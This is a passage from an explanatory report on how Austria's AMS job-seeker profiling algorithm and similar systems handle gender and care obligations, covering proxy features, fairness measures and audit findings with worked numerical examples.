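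Zezulka and Genin estimate that vocational and computer courses reduced the risk of long-term unemployment by about 11 percentage points on average, while job-search and employment programmes raised it by 2 to 3 points. Support was spread unevenly across the groups. In Eppel and colleagues' reconstruction for 2014 to 2017, the middle group made up 58.8 per cent of unemployed people but 73.6 per cent of those in training. The low group made up 27.8 per cent of unemployed people but 58.3 per cent of those in temporary jobs at social enterprises and non-profit projects. The high group rarely received any of the more expensive kinds of support, so its success rate is probably the closest to what it would have been without help.

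Training the model only on people who received no support would not reliably show how others would do without it. Advisers may have left these people alone because they expected them to manage, and some found work before anyone could offer them anything. The Swiss records that Zezulka and Genin used have the same code for people assigned to no programme and people who left before an assignment. They dropped the 5,076 people who had found a job before the programme start date assumed for them, because keeping them would have made doing nothing look more effective than it was. Estimating people's chances without support requires the methods that economists use to measure its effect.

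### No job offer or no childcare

The label also leaves out why someone didn't work. Suppose one mother applies for 40 jobs and gets no offers, while another turns down a bakery job because the shift starts at five, two hours before the nursery opens. After seven months, neither has worked a day, so both are labelled as failures in the training data.

The two women need different things. The first might gain from a course or a wage subsidy, while the second already has an employer who wants her. The AMS could act on this difference, since the benefits listed by Eppel and colleagues include a childcare allowance. But a model that learns from days worked will give later clients like these two the same low score, and an adviser could easily take it as a sign that both lack skills. *AMS Algorithm on trial* (Allhutter, Fischer and Mager, 2020) describes the view of job opportunities that administrative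 data provide as "specific and simplified", and here the simplification leaves out the difference in what the two women need.

Adding a feature for care obligations would not explain a low success rate among mothers, because the outcome data would look much the same whether employers turned them down, the nursery was full or they preferred to stay at home.

### The case for simple labels

There are decent arguments against including hours, pay, job quality and the reasons for not working in the label. Employers and insurers report employment anyway, so a count of days employed covers nearly everyone in insured work without asking clients anything. Reasons for not working would have to come from interviews or surveys. Not everyone would reply, and parents with little time might be among the least likely to. A mother might also hesitate to tell the office that pays her benefit that she has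 no childcare.

Advisers could record the reasons instead, but their assumptions about mothers would enter the label. In an AMS pilot, advisers agreed with the computer's estimate of a client's chances in three out of four cases. When they disagreed, they tended to be slightly more pessimistic, and a model trained on their opinions would reproduce that pessimism.

A simple label also lets a service check its forecasts, which it could not do with a label like "ready for the labour market". The AMS compares its forecasts with the results every year. It told the ombud that at least 80% of people placed in the high group at the start of a case reached 90 days of work, and that at least 85% of those placed in the low group did not reach 180 days.

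Short observation periods also let developers use more recent cases. A seven-month label is known after seven months, while a 24-month label takes two years. Kern and colleagues had to leave out spells that began in 2017 because their data ended before a full year had passed.

These are good reasons to count something simple, but they do not favour one simple count over another. Accuracy is a poor way to choose between them, because almost any forecast of a rare outcome looks accurate. Kern and colleagues' best model classified 84.7 per cent of the 2016 spells correctly when it flagged the tenth with the highest predicted risk. Only 12.8 per cent of the spells became long-term, so predicting long-term unemployment for nobody would have been right 87.2 per cent of the time.

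An employment service could instead compare the labels directly. The insurance records that show who worked 90 days in seven months also show who worked 180 days in 24 months, or any other number, and the service's own register shows who left without a job. The service could calculate women's and men's success rates under each definition before training a model, with very little work. If the gap changed sign between labels, as it does in the invented records, the service would at least have to explain its choice.

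## Including gender, removing it, and the features that stand in for it

Developers must also decide which features the model may use. In Austria, the most disputed feature was sex. The published equation included a coefficient of −0.14 for women, which raised public concern about discrimination. According to Allhutter and colleagues, the AMS answered that the system captured the "harsh reality" of the labour market.

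Deleting the gender term from a model would raise some women's scores a little, but the model can still learn much of the difference between women and men from their work histories, occupations and hours.

### Three designs

Developers can include sex as a feature (a gender-aware model), leave it out (a gender-blind model), or fit separate models to women's and men's records. In a logistic regression whose only other feature is few days worked, the three designs look like this.

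| Design | Rule | Difference between a woman and a man with the same record |
|---|---|---|
| Gender-aware | z = b₀ + b₁ × woman + b₂ × few days | Always b₁ |
| Gender-blind | z = b₀ + b₂ × few days | None |
| Separate models | Women: z = w₀ + w₂ × few days; men: z = m₀ + m₂ × few days | Depends on the record |

Separate models for women and men can pick up patterns that a single gender weight misses. Employers might forgive a two-year gap in a woman's record because they assume she was on parental leave, but question the same gap in a man's. However, each model learns from fewer people, so its weights are less certain.

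AMAS fits more than one row of the table. Its published equation is gender-aware, but the actual scores came from a table of success rates that worked more like separate models. Where Synthesis had dropped sex to enlarge a small group, the score was gender-blind.

A single gender weight can have the wrong sign for part of the population. Szabo's (2022) master's thesis, *Algorithmic Profiling in the Austrian Labor Market*, examined 1,133 job seekers aged 18 to 28 in Vienna. Almost 40 per cent of the women reached AMAS's short-term target of 90 days' work in seven months, compared with about 30 per cent of the men. The published equation would still subtract 0.14 from the young women's z. These are raw rates, and the women may have had better records in other respects, but if the reversal is real, a model with one gender weight for all ages could not capture it.

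Allhutter and colleagues raise the more basic objection that systems like AMAS tend to treat gender as a fixed either-or attribute, although its meaning depends on context and on a person's other characteristics. Separate models for women and men partly address this by letting the effect of gender vary with age, health or citizenship, but they still divide everyone into two groups.

### Why the gap survives removal

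Suppose a service has 100 female and 100 male clients, and 75 of the women but only 25 of the men have a short work history. A man with a long history has a 60 per cent chance of finding work. Being a woman lowers the chance by 4 percentage points, and a short history lowers it by 20.

If the developers leave out gender and fit the model again, the weight for a short history changes. Economists call this omitted-variable bias. In its simplest form, with one remaining yes/no feature, the formula is:

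new weight = old weight + (gender weight × d)

Here d is the share of women among people who have the feature, minus the share of women among people who don't. In the example, 75 per cent of clients with a short history are women, compared with 25 per cent of those with a long one, so d is 0.5. The new weight is −20 + (−4 × 0.5) = −22 points. The constant also falls, from 60 to 59, because some clients with a long history are women, and the model can no longer account for their lower chances separately.

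| | People | Gender-aware score | Gender-blind score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man, long history | 75 | 60% | 59% |
| Man, short history | 25 | 40% | 37% |
| Woman, long history | 25 | 56% | 59% |
| Woman, short history | 75 | 36% | 37% |
| Average for men | 100 | 55% | 53.5% |
| Average for women | 100 | 41% | 42.5% |

Removing gender narrows the gap between the averages from 14 points to 11. Ten of the original 14 points came from women's shorter work histories, and these remain. The other four came from gender itself, and one of them remains because the model now penalises short histories more heavily. Men with short histories lose three points because their records resemble women's.

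The same arithmetic gives a formula for the gap that remains:

remaining gap = gap from the other features + (gender effect × R²)

R² is the share of the variation in sex that the other features explain. It is 0 if they don't help predict a person's sex and 1 if they predict it perfectly. In the example it is 0.25, so the remaining gap is 10 + (4 × 0.25) = 11 points. The more features a model has, the higher R² tends to be and the less deleting gender reduces the gap. Both formulas hold exactly for linear models. Logistic regression and more complex methods show the same tendency, but their weights also shift for other reasons.

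A single feature can help predict a worker's sex. Going by Austrian employment and part-time rates for 2025, about three quarters of part-time workers are women, compared with a third of full-time workers. Part-time status alone therefore explains about 15 per cent of the variation in sex among people in work. Adding occupation and recent breaks from work would explain more of it.

A proxy for one characteristic may be useless for another. Allhutter and colleagues warn that AMAS's feature for the local job market could be a proxy for belonging to an ethnic minority, because minorities may be concentrated in certain districts. It is a very weak proxy for sex, because women and men live in every district in roughly equal numbers.

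### A career break in the Austrian equation

In the equation published by Holl and colleagues, a career break can lower a jobseeker's score more than the gender term does. The table compares the steadily employed man from the earlier example with a mother who has the same record except for a break that takes her below the 75 per cent cut-off for days worked.

| | z | Short-term score |
|---|---|---|
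| Man, steadily employed | 0.75 | 68% |
| Woman with care obligations and a career break | 0.75 − 0.74 − 0.14 − 0.15 = −0.28 | 43% |
| The same woman, without the gender and care terms | 0.75 − 0.74 = 0.01 | 50% |

Deleting both terms gives her back 7 of the 25 points that separate her from the man. The other 18 come from the break.

This calculation only crosses out two terms, but a service that dropped them would normally retrain the model. Suppose women made up 60 per cent of clients with few days worked and 35 per cent of the rest. Then d would be 0.25, and omitting gender would move the weight for few days worked from −0.74 to about −0.78. If women held 20 per cent of production jobs and 60 per cent of service jobs, the bonus for production jobs, which men mostly hold, would rise from 0.17 to about 0.23. These shares are invented and the linear-model formula is only approximate here,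 but the direction of the changes is clear enough. Retraining would probably raise the score of a woman with a break slightly less than crossing out the terms does.

The equation may also not apply to her, because it covers only people with a continuous insurance record. If her time at home had left gaps in that record, AMAS would have used the model for fragmented records, which ignored days worked. She would avoid the −0.74 but lose the credit for her years of work before the break.

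### Coarse categories

How a model divides a feature into categories can matter as much as whether it includes the feature at all. AMAS used a single cut-off for days worked, so someone with 1,027 days fell into the same category as someone who hadn't worked at all. In the example above, one more day would raise the prediction by 18 percentage points.

Under the 75 per cent cut-off, a person who otherwise worked without interruption could miss up to 342 of the 1,370 days and stay in the better category. The mothers in Reiter and Spitzer's data averaged 416 days of leave. If AMAS did not count leave as work, as its definition of this feature suggests, an average leave was enough by itself to put a mother in the worse category. A 65 per cent cut-off would have allowed 479 days away, enough to keep her in the better category. Nothing in the published documentation suggests that Synthesis chose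 75 per cent with parental leave in mind.

The length of the window has a similar effect. AMAS looked back only four years, so the feature would treat a woman who took leave at 28 and lost her job at 35 like someone who had never been away. The penalty falls on mothers who register as unemployed soon after a birth. Over ten years, 416 days of leave would be only 11 per cent of the period, not enough on their own to put a woman below the same 75 per cent cut-off.

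AMAS grouped occupation even more coarsely. It took the first digit of the AMS's occupational code, which has nine values in Synthesis's list, and sorted these into production and services. A nurse therefore counted the same as a shop assistant, however badly hospitals needed nurses. Finer categories could have improved her forecast, but they would also have given the model more information about sex, because "hairdresser" predicts a person's sex much better than "services" does.

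Coarse features also make the gender weight harder to interpret. AMAS had no feature for working hours, pay or exact occupation, and gender may have stood in for all of them. If people looking for part-time work take longer to find a job and most of them are women, the −0.14 partly reflects that delay. With better data, the weight could shrink or grow. It therefore doesn't measure how much employers discriminate, and critics and defenders of the AMS who treat it as if it did read too much into it.

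### What happens when researchers leave gender out

In a larger test on the German records, Kern and colleagues (2021) trained models without gender or nationality and applied them to 89,710 spells of unemployment that began in 2016. They compared ordinary logistic regression with three other methods: penalised logistic regression, which shrinks the weights of features that add little; random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees; and gradient boosting, which adds small trees one after another to correct earlier errors.

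Long-term unemployment was about one percentage point more common in women's spells than in men's. The table shows how many points more (+) or less (−) often the models picked women's spells under three rules for selecting whom to help.

| Model without gender | Highest 10% of risks | Highest 25% | Middle 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | +2 | +3 | 0 |
| Penalised logistic regression | +3 | +6 | −2 |
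| Random forest | +3 | +6 | −3 |
| Gradient boosting | +3 | +7 | −3 |

So a model that wasn't given anyone's sex turned a one-point difference in outcomes into a seven-point difference in selection. Kern and colleagues attribute this to features that correlate with gender. The models had 157 features, including the last wage, the time spent in full-time and marginal jobs, and whether the last job was part-time. Part of the widening also comes from the threshold, as in the Swiss data. Among people with a high-school diploma, the models selected women no more often than men under either high-risk rule, so the extra selection of women must be among people with less schooling.

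The choice of method affected the gender gap more than one might expect, at least under the 25 per cent rule. A service that picked the most accurate model, gradient boosting, would have ended up with the widest gap in the table. The ordinary regression with the narrowest gap was the least accurate.

Kern, Bach and colleagues (2024), in *When Small Decisions Have Big Impact*, then trained the models with and without gender and nationality. They measured accuracy by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen long-term spell a higher risk than a randomly chosen shorter one. Random guessing would score 0.5. For the 2016 spells, gradient boosting scored 0.770 without the two features and 0.771 with them. When it flagged the quarter of spells with the highest predicted risk, it identified 57.6 per cent of long-term spells without the two features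 and 58.0 per cent with them, a difference of around 50 of the 11,508 long-term spells.

We would expect this result if the other features already contained most of the information in gender and nationality. But the study removed the two together, so it can't show what gender contributes by itself. A measure of ranking can also miss a modest error in the level of women's forecasts. If a model set every woman's risk two points too low, it would still rank women correctly among themselves, and its overall score might barely change.

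Bach, Kern and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of modeling decisions in statistical profiling*, compared the lists that different models produced when each flagged the tenth of spells with the highest predicted risk. Random forest and gradient boosting are similar methods with similar accuracy, yet about a fifth of the spells on one list (roughly 1,900 of 8,971) were missing from the other. The lists from ordinary and penalised logistic regression differed by about 30 per cent. The share of women hardly varied between the lists, and the overall pattern was similar when the models could use gender and nationality. An individual woman's chance of selection could therefore depend heavily on the choice of model, even though that choice barely changed the figures for women as a group.

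Szabo's thesis varies the features the most, comparing 14 sets, some copied from AMAS and others drawn from a survey of the job seekers' behaviour, attitudes and personality. It tests five types of model on each set. Models that used neither gender nor citizenship tended to assign women and men to the groups in more equal shares, but their forecasts were the least accurate.

That can be reconciled with the German results, because the sets without gender also lacked most of the work history that could have stood in for it. Removing gender and its proxies together narrows the gap but also discards the information that makes the forecast useful. The thesis doesn't test the effect of removing only gender from an otherwise unchanged set.

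More detailed categories didn't help either. When the AMAS features were expanded, for example to include all occupational classes instead of two, the models did slightly worse than with the original categories. But they learned from only about 850 people, which left few examples in each category. The result is therefore weak evidence of what the AMS could have done with over a million cases a year. The test set had only 160 people. If half were women, chance alone could typically move the gap between women's and men's shares by seven or eight percentage points.

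### Australia, the United States and Flanders

Australia's Job Seeker Classification Instrument, which dates from the 1990s, openly includes gender. According to Kern and colleagues' 2021 study, its score combines 18 weighted features, which also include age, education and employment history. The weights come from a logistic regression that the government has updated several times. The score measures how disadvantaged someone is in the labour market and is used to help decide what assistance they can get, so a feature that raises a woman's score may bring her more help.

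US states have also had to profile people claiming unemployment benefit since the 1990s, usually with logistic regression. Claimants predicted to use up their entitlement must attend re-employment workshops. Kern and colleagues list the regional unemployment rate, education and occupational history as common features. Gender is not on their list, but that doesn't show that every state leaves it out or that a federal rule requires them to. Even where a state does leave it out, occupational history will still carry some information about gender.

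The Flemish employment service deliberately excludes sensitive characteristics from its model. The model has still wrongly classed migrants as high-risk more often than other people, because features such as language skills correlate strongly with origin. This evidence concerns migration, not gender, but it shows the same mechanism in a system built for actual use.

### The case for keeping gender

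One argument for including gender is that differences between women and men may otherwise go unnoticed. This is a good reason to keep gender in the records, but not necessarily to use it in the model. Kern and colleagues calculated scores without using sex, but they could still measure the seven-point gap in Germany because they knew each person's sex. A service that deleted this information could not run that check.

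The stronger argument is about accuracy. In the invented example, the gender-blind model overestimated women's chances by 1.5 points on average and underestimated men's by the same amount. If the service gave courses to people with poor prospects, some women would miss out because the model had overestimated their prospects. Zezulka and Genin want a model to reflect women's lower chances where they are real, as do Kuppler and colleagues, whom Szabo cites. In their view, a forecast is fair when everyone faces the same risk of error, and the service decides who deserves what when it allocates help.

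A service that gives less help to people with poor prospects could still use such a forecast against women. Whether to include gender also depends on how much accuracy it adds. With 157 detailed features, the German models gained almost no accuracy from gender and nationality. The published AMAS equation had only twelve features, most of them crude, so gender probably added more there, and removing it would probably have increased errors for both sexes. Separate models for women and men might have fitted women even better, especially young women, but neither the German studies nor Szabo's thesis tried them.

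If gender were removed, a woman and a man with identical records would get identical scores, and no adviser would have to explain to her why her gender had lowered her score. None of these measurements capture that effect, which may be worth a small loss of accuracy. A career break would still lower a woman's score, as it would for the few men who had taken one.

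## Care obligations as a feature

AMAS also had a yes-or-no feature for care obligations, separate from the career breaks that care causes. Holl and colleagues label it a "Synthesis-Konzept", meaning one of the company's own constructs, but do not define it. The documentation therefore doesn't show how old a woman's youngest child had to be before she no longer counted as having care obligations, or whether looking after a parent counted.

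The equation subtracts 0.15 for anyone with care obligations, without specifying sex. Two pages later, a list of the model's features restricts this one to women, with "nur für Frauen" (only for women) in brackets after it.

The restriction is also the reason why AMAS had 81,000 possible combinations of features instead of 108,000. Holl and colleagues print a multiplication that comes to 108,000 but give the result as 81,000, which is right only if the factor of 2 for care drops to 1 for men:

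women: 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 50 × 5 = 54,000
men: 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 1 × 2 × 50 × 5 = 27,000

The 27,000 missing combinations are those for men with care obligations. The AMS repeated the total of 81,000 six months later in its letter to the ombud for equal treatment, so the figure was not a slip.

Clients were unlikely to find out that the care obligations feature applied only to women. The AMS guide tells advisers to list "care obligations (yes/no)" among the personal characteristics in the calculation, but doesn't mention this restriction. A father who asked would reasonably have concluded that the calculation included his care obligations.

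### The defence and its limits

The AMS defended the design by telling the ombud that regressions during development had shown that care obligations affected the job chances of unemployed women but not of unemployed men. The letter doesn't give the estimated effect for men, its margin of error or how many men in the data had care obligations.

The number of men with care obligations in the data strongly affects how precisely their care weight can be estimated. If the data included 1,000 such men and about half found work, the 95 per cent margin of error on the weight would be about ±0.12. An effect nearly as large as the women's −0.15 could then be statistically indistinguishable from zero. With 100,000 men, the margin would shrink to about ±0.01.

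The main population had plenty of men's cases (about 270,000), but Synthesis also had to know which of these men were carers. The Austrian insurance database records children's births only for mothers. Synthesis would have found few male carers by looking for men's own periods of parental leave, and most of the men it found through a register of fathers would have had a partner who did most of the caring.

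In the second case, even a precise estimate of zero could hide a large disadvantage for a small group. Suppose 60 per cent of men without children find work. Out of every 100 fathers, 95 have a partner who does most of the care, and 61 per cent of them find work. The other five do most of the care themselves, and only 45 per cent of them find work. The average for all fathers is 60.2 per cent, so a regression would show practically no effect of having children, although fathers who do most of the care are 15 percentage points less likely to find work than men without children.

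A small average effect is a fair reason to leave care obligations out of a forecast for men in general, but it doesn't justify treating a particular father as if he had no children to look after. Leaving care out also had a practical advantage in AMAS, because splitting men by care obligations would have left more combinations of characteristics with fewer than ten cases.

Such a father could lose support because of the omission. The steadily employed man in the earlier example scored 68 per cent, which put him in the high group. If he were raising children and the women's care weight applied to him, he would score 65 per cent and move to the middle group, where the AMS planned to offer more help.

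The AMS's argument that leaving out real disadvantages would distort the results supports including caring fathers. Austria's labour minister, Kocher (2021), made a related argument in *Einsatz des AMS-Algorithmus*, a reply to members of parliament. He wrote that a probability cannot itself discriminate and can only reflect discrimination in the labour market. But AMAS could not show a disadvantage for caring fathers, because its developers had decided not to distinguish them from other men.

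### How an arrangement becomes a trait

Whether a parent can take a job depends on decisions made by several people. The parents agree on who collects the child, an employer sets the shifts, and someone else decides when the nursery closes. AMAS reduced these arrangements to a "yes" for care obligations in the mother's record and recorded nothing about them in the father's.

Allhutter and colleagues criticise AMAS more generally because nearly all its features describe the job seeker, while the weights depend on employers' hiring practices and the wider economy. Clients and advisers can see the features much more easily than the weights, so a low score can seem to result from the person's own characteristics. Allhutter and colleagues also point out that a job seeker could have influenced some features only in advance and at considerable sacrifice, for example by not having children.

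A mother could do little to change how care obligations affect her score. If she found a nursery place or the father cut his hours, her chances of finding work might improve considerably, but the feature would stay at "yes".

The care weight also partly reflects how the AMS defined a job in the outcome label. Epicenter.works had asked whether the definition of success put single parents and carers at a disadvantage. The AMS replied that success meant an unsubsidised job with full social insurance, which could be part-time, and that it saw no disadvantage for any group. Marginal jobs did not count under that definition, although the model's documentation leaves this open. A mother with childcare for only two mornings a week might take a marginal job because nothing larger fits, and AMAS would then record her as not having found work.

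### A formula for both sexes

The developers could have let the data decide whether care mattered for men. In a logistic regression, this takes an *interaction term*, which allows the effect of one feature to depend on another:

z = b₀ + b₁ × woman + b₂ × care + b₃ × (woman × care) + other features

The last care term counts only for women with care obligations, because the product is zero for everyone else. For people who are otherwise alike, the formula gives:

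| | Without care obligations | With care obligations | Effect of care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | b₀ | b₀ + b₂ | b₂ |
| Women | b₀ + b₁ | b₀ + b₁ + b₂ + b₃ | b₂ + b₃ |

The published AMAS equation is a special case in which b₂ is fixed at zero, b₁ is −0.14 and b₃ is −0.15. If the AMS was right about men, estimating b₂ would have given a value close to zero and hardly changed anyone's score. Estimating it would also have given outsiders a figure and a margin of error to check. If care lowered men's and women's chances equally, b₃ would have been close to zero instead.

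Separate models for women and men would also have given men their own care weight. Ireland estimated its profiling model this way, and the AMS told the ombud that it had been particularly interested in the Irish model, among others. The AMAS table already separated women and men wherever it had enough cases, so adding care for men would have required the missing 27,000 combinations and data on which men were carers, but no new method.

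Neither design would identify the five fathers in the example above if the data only recorded who had children, because the weight b₂ would still be an average over all 100 fathers. Identifying the five requires a better measure of care.

### Young women with and without children

AMAS had a separate model for young adults, in which gender and care had very different weights. *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling: The AMAS Case* (Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs this model using odds ratios from documentation published in 2020. In this reconstruction, being a woman adds 0.20 to z and having care obligations subtracts 1.05. A young woman without care obligations therefore scores higher than a man with the same record, while one with care obligations scores 0.85 lower than he does.

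Care probably weighs so much more here than in the adult equation partly because the young-adult model has no feature for days worked. In the adult equation, the −0.74 for few days worked captures much of the effect of a long parental leave, and the −0.15 for care captures only the rest. In the young-adult model, the care weight probably captures both. Children of women under 25 also tend to be very young.

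The exact size of these weights is doubtful. Achterhold and colleagues state that they converted the odds ratios into weights using base-10 logarithms, but logistic regression normally uses natural logarithms, as the adult equation does. An odds ratio is the factor by which a feature multiplies a person's odds of success (the probability of success divided by the probability of failure). The table shows the odds ratio that each kind of logarithm implies.

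| Young-adult model | Weight | Odds ratio if base 10 | Odds ratio if natural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | +0.20 | 1.58 | 1.22 |
| Care obligations | −1.05 | 0.09 | 0.35 |
| Woman with care obligations | −0.85 | 0.14 | 0.43 |
| Vocational school | +1.10 | 12.6 | 3.0 |

A vocational qualification would raise a 50 per cent chance of finding work to 93 per cent if the weights are base-10 logarithms, and to 75 per cent if they are natural logarithms. The second figure is much more believable, so the weights are probably natural logarithms with the wrong label. But the difference is too large to rely on plausibility alone, since care obligations would reduce a 50 per cent chance to 8 per cent with base 10 and to 26 per cent with natural logarithms. Anyone converting the weights to probabilities should first check the odds ratios in the 2020 documentation. The change of sign between women with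 and without care obligations holds in either case.

The missing definition of care caused a further problem. Achterhold and colleagues had survey data on how many children people had, so they counted every woman with at least one child as having care obligations and every man as having none. They therefore applied a weight based on one definition of care to people classified under another. Their rule counted a woman as a carer even if her child lived with its father, but left out a childless woman nursing her grandmother.

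A lower score could bring young mothers more support, because clients under 25 could not be placed in the low group. The care weight would tend to keep these mothers in the middle group, although the reconstructed model put young women overall into the high group more often than young men. A 22-year-old father raising a child alone would be more likely than a mother in the same position to be placed in the high group, where he would get less support.

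### Other ways to record care

A service could record care in ways that say more about what keeps a person from working. Each suits some uses better than others.

| What the service records | What it could do with the answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Care obligations, yes or no | Adjust a score | Doesn't show what the obstacle is |
| Number and ages of children, for both parents | Make a finer forecast; plan a return to work | Doesn't show which parent provides the care |
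| Care allowance paid to a parent or parent-in-law | Estimate how many clients may be caring for relatives | Doesn't show who in the family helps |
| Childcare place and its opening hours | Pay a childcare allowance; help find a place | Goes out of date quickly |
| Days and hours the client can work | Suggest suitable vacancies | Depends on what clients feel able to say |

The age of the youngest child would clearly improve forecasts. In Reiter and Spitzer's data, about twice as many mothers were back at work three years after a first birth as after one year, but a yes/no feature gives both groups the same weight. The number of children could matter too, since the gender gap in employment widens with family size. Kleven and colleagues' use of child-benefit claims shows that Austrian registers can link most children to their fathers, but an employment service may not have access to registers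 used for research.

Care for older relatives also shows up in administrative data. EcoAustria's *Arbeitsmarktspezifische Auswirkungen von familiärem Pflegebedarf* (2025) uses care-allowance payments in wage-tax statistics to identify people who need care, and studies the employment of their children and children-in-law. But a daughter who visits her mother every day and a son who lives abroad would look the same in such data, even though women are more likely to take on this kind of care.

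Information on childcare places and working hours is less useful for a forecast at first, because a model can learn only from past clients whose answers the service recorded. But it could help an adviser straight away, without any forecast. A client who is free from eight to one needs different vacancies from one who can work late shifts, whatever the reason. If the nursery closes at noon, the adviser can look for a childcare place with longer hours or a job with shorter shifts.

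The AMS did see childcare as something to act on. In its guide, it tells advisers to discuss with clients in the low group why their chances are low, lists childcare among the possible reasons, and asks advisers to look for ways to deal with it. But the guide mentions childcare only in connection with low chances. Among women with complete insurance records, 5 per cent scored in the low range when they registered, so most mothers with a childcare problem would have been in another group.

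Studies outside the profiling system also treat care as more than the individual mother's responsibility. In *Hebung des Arbeitskräftepotenziales von Frauen mit Kinderbetreuungspflichten im Bundesland Kärnten*, written for the AMS in Carinthia, Danzer, Riesenfelder and Sorger estimated how many more women with childcare obligations could work and looked for steps that policymakers and others could take. An employment service that recorded which clients had turned down jobs for lack of childcare could give local authorities similar information every month.

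Using the job-chance score to decide who gets this kind of help would be a mistake. In 2019, the AMS was discussing whether women with high scores should have access to its programme for returning to work after a break, since taking part might delay their return. That concern is reasonable for a long course, but a woman with an excellent work history can have a high score and no nursery place, and the score would not show her problem.

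The service could keep information about childcare out of the forecast and use it only to arrange help. Clients would then have less reason to fear that an honest answer would count against them. Advisers would also have to ask fathers about childcare, or the new records would again show only women providing it.

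## What audits found

A list of weights shows how a model treats each feature separately, but not how it treats women and men overall. Testing that requires running the model on real clients and comparing its predictions with their actual outcomes. Researchers and employment services have done this in several countries. The results depend a good deal on the measure used, because a model can treat women and men equally by one measure and unequally by another.

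### Three measures and why they conflict

| Measure | Among whom | What should be equal for women and men |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | Everyone | The share predicted to find work |
| Equal error rates | People who didn't find work | The share wrongly predicted to find work |
| | People who did find work | The share wrongly predicted to stay unemployed |
| Equal reliability | People predicted to find work | The share who find it |

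Someone who wants courses to reach women and men alike will compare the share of each group that gets a place. Error rates matter to a woman who got no help because a model wrongly predicted that she would find work. Advisers need scores to be reliable, so that 70 per cent means the same thing for every client.

When women and men find work at different rates, a model can't have equal error rates and equally reliable predictions for both sexes unless it is perfect or useless. Suppose 60 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women find work. For both sexes, the model identifies two thirds of the people who find work, and 80 per cent of its predictions of work are correct. It then wrongly predicts work for 10 of the 40 men who don't find it, but for only 5 of the 70 women.

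| Invented example | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Found work | 60 | 30 |
| Didn't find work | 40 | 70 |
| Predicted to find work, and did | 40 | 20 |
| Predicted to find work, but didn't | 10 | 5 |
| Wrongly predicted to find work, as a share of those who didn't | 25% | 7% |

Among people who don't find work, men are three and a half times as likely as women to have been predicted to find it. To raise the women's rate to the men's 25 per cent, the model would have to wrongly predict work for 17 or 18 women instead of five. Only 53 per cent of the women it predicted would find work would then do so.

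The general formula is:

share wrongly predicted to find work = p ÷ (1 − p) × (1 − v) ÷ v × c

Here p is the base rate, v is the reliability of a prediction of work, and c is the share of successful people whom the model identified. If v and c are the same for women and men but p is not, the error rates must differ. The only exceptions are a model that never wrongly predicts work and one that predicts it for nobody. Achterhold and colleagues credit the general result to Chouldechova and to Kleinberg and colleagues. Predicting work for equal shares of women and men is even harder to combine with the other criteria, since even a perfect forecast would predict work for 60 men and 30 women.

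Because the measures conflict, a model can't score perfectly on all of them, but it can still improve on several at once. In the Vienna study described below, corrections aimed at error rates also narrowed the gap in shares.

### AMAS's own figures

Holl and colleagues published results by sex for the 2018 version of AMAS, based on about 270,000 men's and 170,000 women's cases with complete records. The predictions were almost equally reliable for women and men. In the high group, they were right in 80 per cent of cases for both sexes. In the low group, they were right in 85 per cent of men's cases and 84 per cent of women's.

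But the shares of men's and women's cases in the high range were far from equal.

| Per 100 cases at the start | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| In the high range | 39 | 21 |
| In the high range, and reached 90 days' work | 31 | 17 |
| In the high range, but didn't | 8 | 4 |

Holl and colleagues don't give the overall success rates of women and men, so the error rates can't be calculated. But the table shows that at least one error rate must differ between women and men. Before rounding, each of the men's numbers is 1.86 times the women's. For AMAS to have picked out the same share of successful men as of successful women, men would need 1.86 times as many successes per 100 cases as women. For it to have wrongly picked out the same share of unsuccessful men as of unsuccessful women, men would also need 1.86 times as many failures. Both can't be true, because men's successes and failures would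 then add up to 186 per 100 cases.

If men did better overall, as their scores suggest, then men who failed to find enough work were at least 1.86 times as likely to have scored in the high range as women who also failed to. The AMS planned to offer people in that range less help, so by this measure AMAS's errors affected men more than women.

The matching hit rates for men and women are also less impressive than they look. Holl and colleagues report how many cases went into the estimate but mention no separate test set. If the scores came from a table of past success rates, as Eppel and colleagues describe, every combination of features in the high group had a success rate above 66 per cent among the cases used to calculate it. A hit rate above 66 per cent on those cases was therefore guaranteed for both sexes. The AMS's later yearly checks are better evidence, but the figures it gave the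 ombud were not broken down by sex.

The low range included about 8,500 women's cases (5 per cent of all women's cases) and about 8,100 men's (3 per cent), although women had only 39 per cent of cases overall. These results cover only people with complete records on the day they registered. There are no hit rates by sex for people with fragmented records, a group that includes those returning to work after a break.

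### Who could check what

Holl and colleagues worked for the company that built the model and could use all its data. Outside researchers have usually had to rebuild a model from documents or train their own. The most useful evidence should come from systems in use, but employment services often audit their own systems.

In *Using Artificial Intelligence to classify Jobseekers*, Desiere and Struyven (2020) examined the model used by the Flemish employment service. Sweden's employment service, Arbetsförmedlingen, and Norway's welfare agency, NAV, reported on the tools they use in *Matchningstjänster* (2026) and *Profilering av arbeidssøkere* (2025), respectively.

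| Study | What it examined | Material |
|---|---|---|
| Holl and colleagues | AMAS before its launch, checked by the developer | The model and about 440,000 cases |
| Achterhold and colleagues | A reconstruction of AMAS's model for young adults | Published weights, and data on 678 people |
| Kern and colleagues | A simulation of profiling in Germany | Their own models, and a 2 per cent sample of employment records |
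| Desiere and Struyven | The Flemish system in use | The model, compared with a simple rule |
| Arbetsförmedlingen | The Swedish system in use, checked by its operator | The service's own tool and data |
| NAV | The Norwegian system in use, checked by its operator | The agency's own registers, and interviews with advisers |

A reconstruction or simulation shows what a model would predict, but not what advisers would do with the prediction. Germany has no such model in general use to audit, because advisers estimate job seekers' prospects themselves. Kern and colleagues also list Denmark and Poland among the countries that discuss, test or use statistical profiling, but give no results by gender for either.

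### Young job seekers in Vienna

Achterhold and colleagues describe their study as the first empirical evaluation of AMAS with a focus on fairness. They used a survey of 1,246 people aged 18 to 28 who registered with the AMS in Vienna between April and September 2014. Interviewers spoke to participants shortly after registration and again a year later, and the survey team linked their answers to employment records.

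The audit used the 678 people who were under 25, the age group for AMAS's young-adult model. The researchers set aside 30 per cent of them for testing and trained a comparison model on the rest. They calculated everyone's AMAS score from the published weights and put those scoring above 66 per cent in the high group and everyone else in the middle group.

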